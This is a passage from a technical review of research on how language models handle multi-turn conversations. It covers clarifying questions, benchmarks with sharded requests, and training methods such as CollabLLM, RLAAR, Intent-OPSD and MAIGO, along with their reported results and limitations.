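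REVOIR also takes into account that users may correct a wrong answer. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, it asked less when the simulated user could make corrections, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to tasks such as booking flights and found that it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds.

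### How often models ask

Models rarely ask clarifying questions unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models could recognize ambiguous questions when told to judge them, but in ordinary use they almost always answered without asking for clarification. Claude models asked most often, on up to about 5% of ambiguous questions that came without context.

More reasoning doesn't reliably make models ask more clarifying questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few once its reasoning effort was above the "low" setting, and other reasoning models behaved similarly. The extra reasoning seems to go into composing a better answer. But *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that reasoning models asked more often than other models. That study compared different types of model on a different task, so both results could be right.

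The same study found that people don't usually ask about ambiguous wording either. They tended to act first and then check that they had got it right. A model that rarely asks questions is therefore not necessarily at fault, as long as it asks when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

### Whether the questions help

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. Its 100 programming tasks are based on real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent gets an incomplete request and can question a simulated client without limit, then builds the software with no further contact. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the software passed every test.

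| Model | No questions | With questions | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for Luna and 52% for GLM. The instructions told the agents to ask, so this doesn't show how often they would ask unprompted. The scores without questions are probably lower than they would be with a real client, because the tests depend on details such as how to start the program, and a reasonable guess can fail.

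Questions helped much less in sharded conversations. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, wrote 423 conversations in the style of the 2025 experiment, with a simulated user who can answer questions. They tested four open models that are small by current standards (8 to 12 billion parameters). The figures are the percentage of conversations that succeeded.

| What the model does | Qwen3.5 | Granite 4.1 | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 |
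|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies as usual | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Follows an instruction to ask when unsure | 75.9 | 81.1 | 45.9 | 76.6 |
| Asks whenever a necessary fact is missing | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Asks until the user has nothing to add | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |
| Gets a recap before its final answer | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

In the third row, the researchers used their own labels to trigger questions at the right moments, but Qwen still did worse than when it replied as usual. They also built a detector that uses the model's internal activity to detect whether something is missing. Its scores came within 8 points of those for the perfectly timed questions, so better detection would add little. Asking at random moments lowered scores severely, to between 30% and 58%.

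A recap worked more reliably than well-timed questions. The best questioning policy was to keep asking until the user had no more facts to give, but that point is unpredictable in a real application.

These results don't contradict SWE-Clar. In a sharded conversation, the user eventually gives every fact whether or not the model asks, so asking can only change when the model gets a fact, whereas the SWE-Clar client reveals missing requirements only in reply to a question. Premature answers also did little harm in the runs with the detector, so there was less to gain by preventing them. Conversations containing one succeeded about as often as the rest. Replies were limited to 384 tokens, which may have given the models less wrong material to build on.

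Kamiński and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by how they use the answers to their clarifying questions. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar finding for models trained on financial questions, where answering correctly after a clarification mattered at least as much as deciding when to ask for one.

### Training on how the conversation turns out

Models may have learned to guess what a user wants instead of asking because people rate replies one at a time. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy et al., 2024) adds that these raters are less likely to see conversations in which a model asks a question.

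Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed the reward so that a reply gets credit for what happens later. If g is the user's goal, the reward for a reply m is

reward(m) = the expected value of R(conversation so far + m + future turns, given g)

R = task score − length penalty + interactivity score

The task score compares the final result with a reference answer. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A language model assigns an interactivity score between 0 and 1.

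Real future turns aren't available during training, so the method simulates them:

1. The model produces several possible replies to the same message.
2. For each one, a language model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns.
3. The formula scores each continued conversation.
4. Training makes the replies that led to better conversations more likely.

Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computation. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The original model writes it at once and adds steps the user didn't request, such as deleting common words. CollabLLM first asks about the user's preferences. The finished program scores higher on immediate helpfulness, but the question scores higher under the new reward because asking it leads to a program that passes the tests.

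The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the original model, both with and without an instruction to ask questions.

| Task and measure | Original model | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documents (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code (% passing) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths (% correct) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% is the average relative gain over the model told to ask questions. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2 and 4 points, and CollabLLM still fails more than 80% of the code and maths tasks. The paper also reports a 46.3% gain in interactivity, which is less surprising because training rewarded the model for it.

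Training made the model ask for clarification more often, but not always when it was needed. On a set of questions it had not trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model and 15% for GPT-4o. It also did so on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

In the user study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. With CollabLLM, 57% rated the result 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% for the original model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people took 10.4% less time. These results are encouraging, but everyone had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so people who would have been happy with a quick draft couldn't stop early.

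### Rewarding a model for holding back

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained models directly on sharded conversations. Their method, RLAAR, gives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each practice conversation. In most conversations, the user reveals every shard, and the model earns the reward for a correct final answer. About a tenth of the conversations stop while some shards are still missing, and the model then earns the reward only by writing "Abstain".

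A model trained on long conversations from the start almost never earns a reward, so it learns very little. RLAAR therefore begins with complete problems, then moves on to problems split into two shards. It adds another shard, up to a total of five, whenever the average reward reaches 80% of the level for complete problems.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The training problems were all maths and code.

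| Task | Shards joined, before training | Sharded, before | Sharded, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 88.4 | 72.8 | 82.2 |
| Code | 60.0 | 35.0 | 44.8 |
| Databases | 76.0 | 46.1 | 63.2 |
| Actions | 99.0 | 48.5 | 52.3 |
| Average | 80.9 | 50.6 | 60.6 |

Training recovered about a third of the performance gap between joined and sharded instructions. A final recap recovered more for GPT-4o, but training needs no extra message. The largest gain came on databases, so what the model learned carried over to new tasks. Training the same model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost no benefit.

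Only part of the gain comes from abstaining. The researchers varied the share of unfinished conversations for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and measured its sharded score as a percentage of its score with the shards joined.

| Share of practice conversations left unfinished | Sharded score as % of joined score | Correctly abstains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| None | 64.3 | 17.4 |
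| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

Training on sharded conversations alone raised the score by 5.5 points, and the abstention reward added another 7.6. When half the conversations were unfinished, the model abstained so readily that it often failed to answer even when it had all the facts.

Abstaining also works better in the test than it would for many users. The simulated user always sends another fact, so the model only has to wait. Maya may not realise that she left out the time, and an assistant that only says it can't answer yet doesn't tell her what is missing.

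*ICPO* (2026) describes a related method that adds incomplete requests to the training data and adjusts the reward according to whether the request is complete. It reports an average improvement of 75% in multi-turn conversations, which is presumably relative. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small separate component to choose between asking and answering.

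### Whether users want to be asked

Many people would rather react to a draft than answer a list of questions. A draft can also help someone who doesn't yet know what she wants, as in the personal essay example. Repeated questions are worse. In the CollabLLM study, a participant complained that the model told to ask questions "asked me the same questions over and over", and people took about 6% longer with it than with the original model. There was also a complaint that CollabLLM itself asked for information the user had already given.

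*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) measures the demand that clarifying questions place on a user's attention by how many there are, how hard each one is to read, and how little its answer is likely to help. *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding assistants, lists questions like "Can you provide more details?" as failures because they don't specify which details are missing.

People seem to like being asked a few good questions, but the questions bring a different problem. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. The assistant asked half of the people two multiple-choice questions before it replied. Two of the three replies each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks.

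| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they checked the replies less and accepted more mistakes. Part of the higher acceptance is reasonable, because the replies they got matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group got options chosen at random. But that can't explain why they accepted 60% of faulty replies when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about and 43% when it was elsewhere, since both kinds of reply matched their preferences equally well. Answering a question about one part of a decision apparently made people trust that part of the reply too much.

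Stating an assumption avoids some of these drawbacks. Maya gets her draft immediately, and the line "I've put 7 pm" shows her what to check. The Model Spec recommends this over asking trivial questions, and it resembles how people act first and then verify.

Stating an assumption works only if the user reads it and can still change the result. Llama 3.1 8B listed its assumptions about Andrew's pastries, and the simulated user ignored them. *ClarEval* counts "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure because the assistant has invented a constraint instead of asking. That seems right for a program that will give wrong results on unsorted data without warning, but too strict for a draft that the user is about to read. Adding a third group to the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, one that receives stated assumptions instead of questions, would show whether people check those replies more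 carefully.

### Mistakes that a question can't prevent

Asking a question helps when information is missing, but much less when the user has already supplied it and the model misuses it. In SWE-Clar, the nine models answered incorrectly on 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, a model described the requirement correctly but failed to build it.

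Rejected proposals are a clear case of this. In the onion problem used by Chen and colleagues, the user has asked for four bags and turned down two, so nothing is left to clarify. Asking "Two bags or four?" would prompt the user to repeat the right number in the latest message, but a model that has mistaken two for the user's choice has no reason to ask.

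## Training models to act on the whole conversation

Models can usually solve a task given in one complete message, even if they fail when the same task is spread over several messages. Developers can use this to retrain them. They give one copy of a model the complete task and another copy the conversation, then adjust the second copy until it answers like the first. Researchers call this self-distillation because the two copies start out identical.

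Distillation normally uses a stronger model as the teacher, but stronger models get lost in sharded conversations too. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) tried this approach in *Found in Conversation*, using Llama 3.1 8B to teach the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The smaller model's score on sharded maths problems fell from 39.2% to 30.7%. When it instead learned from a copy of itself by their method, its score rose to 60.4%.

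### One training step

Chen and colleagues, who built Intent-Eval, designed a version called Intent-OPSD for conversations in which the user may change her mind. It trains on the benchmark's four kinds of conversation (no interruption, clarification, acceptance and rejection). The copy that learns, the student, sees the conversation. The teacher sees one complete message, which depends on what the user decided:

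c = the changed task, if the user accepted the change

c = the original task, in the other three cases

In the onion problem, the user has four bags and suggests two. The teacher's prompt includes only the number four if she rejects the suggestion and only the number two if she accepts it.

A training step then runs as follows:

1. A simulated user talks to the student until it has given every fact and any decision about the change.
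2. The student writes its final answer.
3. The teacher reads its own prompt, followed by the student's answer. At each token of that answer, it gives the probability of every token that could come next. It doesn't write an answer of its own.
4. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's and adjusts the student to bring them closer. The teacher never changes.

The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

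L = (1/n) × [JS(S₁, T₁) + JS(S₂, T₂) + … + JS(Sₙ, Tₙ)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of tokens in the student's final answer |
| Sₜ | The student's probabilities for token t, given the conversation and the answer so far |
| Tₜ | The teacher's probabilities for token t, given the complete task c and the same answer so far |
| JS | Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are |

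To calculate JS, let M be the average of S and T. Then

JS(S, T) = ½ KL(S‖M) + ½ KL(T‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P × log(P/M)

Suppose the user has rejected the two bags and the student's answer reaches the number of bags. In this invented example, the student gives "2" a probability of 70% and "4" 30%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The average is 40% and 60%, and JS is about 0.21. It would be zero if the two predictions were identical and 0.69 if they did not overlap. Training therefore pushes the student towards "4" at the point where it was going wrong. A reward for the final answer would only indicate that there was an error somewhere in the calculation.

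The program averages the loss equally over the four kinds of conversation. It applies the loss only to the final answer, so the student's earlier replies stay in the conversation but training doesn't correct them directly.

Because the teacher can only help with tasks it can solve, Chen and colleagues kept a training task only if the teacher solved both the original and the changed version. They started with 500 candidates for each task type and kept between 201 and 455, depending on the model and task type.

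### Results on accepted and rejected changes

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 26B with Intent-OPSD. For comparison, they also used ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations to train each model to reproduce the teacher's correct answers. The four models' average score rose from 40.31% to 47.39% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 51.12% with Intent-OPSD. The table breaks these averages down by what the user does and then by task.

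| | Before training (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Intent-OPSD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| Clarification | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| Acceptance | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| Rejection | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |
| Actions | 44.7 | 64.7 | 66.1 |
| Databases | 30.7 | 37.0 | 42.8 |
| Maths | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.4 |
| Code | 39.2 | 39.6 | 41.2 |

Scores rose by 21 points on actions but by only 2 on code. Chen and colleagues suggest that choosing the right value is often enough to fix a software command, while a program can fail for many other reasons.

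Before training, these four models averaged about 85% on the original tasks when each was given in a single message. Intent-OPSD therefore recovered about a third of the loss in conversations without an interruption, but only 13% of the loss after a rejection.

Rejections are the hardest test of whether a model can distinguish what the user wants from what she has only mentioned, and Intent-OPSD did no better on them than ordinary fine-tuning. Models scored lower after a rejection than after a clarification, and training widened this gap from 11 points to 17. The models had become better at putting the pieces of a task together, but this helped less when one piece was a proposal they should ignore. On maths, Qwen3-8B's score after a rejection fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

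After four rejected proposals in a row, ordinary fine-tuning scored 38.6% and Intent-OPSD 35.2%. But fine-tuning may have reached its scores partly by teaching the model to ignore proposals, which would help after rejections and hurt after acceptances. On actions, it raised Qwen3-8B's score after rejections from 39% to 58% and lowered its score after acceptances from 46% to 32%. Intent-OPSD raised both scores, to 56% and 66%. It also handled the user's decisions somewhat better overall, averaging 44.8% across acceptances and rejections on all tasks, compared with 41.1% for fine-tuning.

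### Learning to wait, then to answer

*Found in Conversation* deals with the simpler case where everything the user says still applies. Its teacher receives the pieces of the request joined into one message, as in the CONCAT condition of the 2025 experiment.

The first stage of training is ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to say that information is missing, or to ask for it, until the user has supplied everything. In the second stage, the student has a conversation in its own words, and training matches its probabilities on the final answer to the teacher's. The teacher writes that answer, whereas in Intent-OPSD the student does.

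Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained five models on GSM8K maths problems and tested them on the 103 sharded problems from 2025, which they had kept out of the training set.

| Model | Pieces joined, before (%) | Sharded, before (%) | Sharded, after (%) | Complete message, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 62.5 → 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 72.5 → 73.8 |
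| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 84.2 → 83.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82.9 → 79.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 88.3 → 89.8 |

Training closed between 75% and 100% of the performance gap between getting the pieces of a request joined in one message and getting them spread over several. Performance on single messages changed little, except that the smallest model lost 7.6 points when it received the pieces joined together.

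For Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage raised the sharded score from 44.7% to 55.6%, and the second raised it to 71.7%. When the earlier replies in the second stage came from a fixed collection, the score reached only 60.0%, so it seems important for the student to practise on conversations it produced itself. Merely instructing the models to wait for all the facts raised the scores of OLMo and Phi-4 by about 7 points and lowered those of the other three.

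Some of the improvement comes from the models answering more often. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave no answer after the last message in 22.2% of conversations, which the test counts as failures. Training cut this to 3.3%. If the trained model's extra answers were right about as often as its other answers, they would account for about 14 points of its 27-point gain. The same estimate for Qwen2.5 is only 3 of 20 points, so answering more often can't be the whole explanation.

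The evidence that the skill transfers to other tasks is weaker. The models improved greatly on database and action tasks, but only after further fine-tuning on 96 to 201 database examples or 45 to 67 action examples. On action tasks split over several messages, Phi-4 rose from 29.9% to 89.0%, well above the 74.5% it had scored on complete messages. Chen, Wu and Leskovec explain that the extra examples taught it the strict format the grader requires. They don't report fine-tuning the original Phi-4 on the same examples, which would be needed to separate the effect of those examples from that of the maths training.

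They also ran a small test of corrections, which the training conversations never contained. In 20 problems, the user stated false values and later corrected them. The trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5%, compared with 71.0% when the user made no mistakes. This is encouraging, but they didn't run the untrained model on the same conversations, and in the maths test by Tack and colleagues, models without special training lost very little when the user revised a detail.

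### Teaching with the old replies removed

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, aim at the harm done by a model's own earlier replies, which Laban and Hayashi and others had described. Their method also trains the replies in the middle of the conversation. At the third turn, for example, the two copies see

student: (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃)

teacher: (u₁, u₂, u₃)

where u stands for the user's messages and a for the student's replies. The teacher knows no more about the task than the student does at that point, but no old guesses can mislead it. For the final answer, the teacher sees all the user's messages and a restatement of the complete task.

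The method gives a middle reply less weight if the two copies disagree strongly about it, because the comparison is then probably less reliable. About a fifth of the training steps use complete messages, so that the model doesn't get worse at them. The teacher in MAIGO also changes during training, because its weights are a running average of the student's.

| Model | Complete message, before → after (%) | Sharded, before → after (%) | Share of loss recovered |
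|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.3 → 78.6 | 52.8 → 66.1 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.0 → 67.5 | 43.5 → 58.2 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.2 → 73.6 | 50.7 → 66.1 | 75% |

These are averages over maths, actions, databases and code. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gain on actions was again the largest, from 17.8% to 46.8%. Without training on middle replies, the 7B model's sharded average was 4.5 points lower, so about two-thirds of the gain in that average came from training the final answer.

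The researchers trained a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each of the four tasks, using about 6,400 examples per task. They also trained one adapter on all four tasks together, and it scored 68.3% on sharded conversations. This shows that one model can learn all four, but the researchers did not test any adapter on a kind of task it had not been trained on.

An alternative that needs no training is to delete the model's old replies. When Zheng, Zhu and colleagues did this before the untrained 7B model wrote its final reply, its average score rose by 16.5 points, slightly more than the 13.3 points gained by training. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the scoring differed a little. Deletion did better than training on the actions task but worse on the other three. Training also leaves the old replies in the conversation, and the model needs them if the user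 writes "yes, book that one".

### Rewards based on the complete request

Other researchers have used reinforcement learning, which scores whole replies, for the same purpose. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, reward a final answer for being correct and also for being one that the original model would probably have written after reading the complete request. If pₜ is the probability that the original model gives token t of the answer in that situation, the second reward is

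R = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If an answer used a number that the user had since corrected, some of its tokens would be unlikely given the complete request, so its reward would be lower. The training uses only conversations in which the model does worse than it does with the complete request.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues object to methods that reward a model for holding back from answering, such as the one by Li and colleagues. They argue that holding back doesn't help when a user makes a full request that contains a mistake and then corrects it. Answering the first message is reasonable in that case, but the model has to learn to discard its answer after the correction.

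They report that their method beats standard fine-tuning and that training on maths also helps with code. In the comparison by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, however, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's sharded average only from 52.8% to 57.6%. Training with a reward for correct answers alone raised it to 55.2%, and MAIGO raised it to 66.1%. Each method was trained for 100 steps, which is fair but may not suit reinforcement learning. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues had also developed one of the methods they compared.

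*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards to keep a short written memory and rewrite it at every turn. It reports that the model recovers up to 60 points on GSM8K and also improves on harder maths and long documents, which it wasn't trained on. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) covers the earlier stage of the conversation and trains very small models to notice when a problem lacks a necessary fact.

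### Familiarity with the test

In all three self-distillation studies, the training conversations closely resemble the test conversations. The tasks differ, but in both sets the user states the aim first, adds one fact per message and stops when the task is complete. Intent-OPSD also trains on the benchmark's messages for proposing, accepting and rejecting a change, and the user always decides in the message after the proposal. A model could learn these patterns and score better without getting better at working out what people want.

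Ordinary fine-tuning produced about two-thirds of Intent-OPSD's total gain, which suggests that practice on sharded conversations matters. But in the experiments with MAIGO, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's score only from 52.8% to 53.0%, so such practice isn't always enough.

The models are also small. Most have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest is Gemma 4 26B. Gemma gained the most from Intent-OPSD, 17 points, which is some reason to expect the method to work on larger models. The strongest models are closed, so only their developers could retrain them this way. Chen and colleagues also don't report single-message scores for their trained models, so it is unclear whether Intent-OPSD makes models worse at single-message requests.

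Several fairly cheap experiments would help to separate goal attribution from familiarity with the format:

- **Other ways of refusing.** The user could say "leave it as it was", or return to the proposal three messages later. A model that has learned the benchmark's phrases would lose much of its gain.
- **Inactive content that was never in the training set.** After practising on rejected proposals, the model would face hypothetical questions, examples and suggestions that nobody answered, like those in Maya's conversation.
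- **Scoring decisions in pairs.** A task would count as solved only if the model got it right both when the user accepted the change and when she rejected it. Ignoring every proposal would then earn nothing.
- **Training without decisions.** One copy would practise only on conversations without proposals. If it did as well after rejections as a copy trained with Intent-OPSD, choosing the teacher's prompt by the user's decision would have added nothing.
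- **Asking for the goal.** Researchers could have the model state what the user wants after a change of task, before and after training, as Tack and colleagues did with GPT 5.1. Better answers with no better statement of the goal would point to something other than goal attribution.

### Where the complete request comes from

All three self-distillation methods need a complete and correct version of every training task. Benchmarks have one because the researchers started with the full task and split it across several messages. For real conversations, someone has to write the full version afterwards. If a user is still working out what she wants from an essay, that version doesn't exist until late in the conversation.

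Writing the teacher's prompt requires working out what the user currently wants, which is also what the student is supposed to learn. In Intent-OPSD, the teacher never has to work out whether the user accepted a change, because the training program already has that information and uses it to pick the prompt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that natural conversations would require reconstructing the active requirements, and they suggest consistency checks and human review for ambiguous cases. With Maya's messages, for example, someone would first have to decide whether she had agreed to Marlow's. If a language model did the reconstruction without such checks, it could make the usual mistakes, and the student would learn them.
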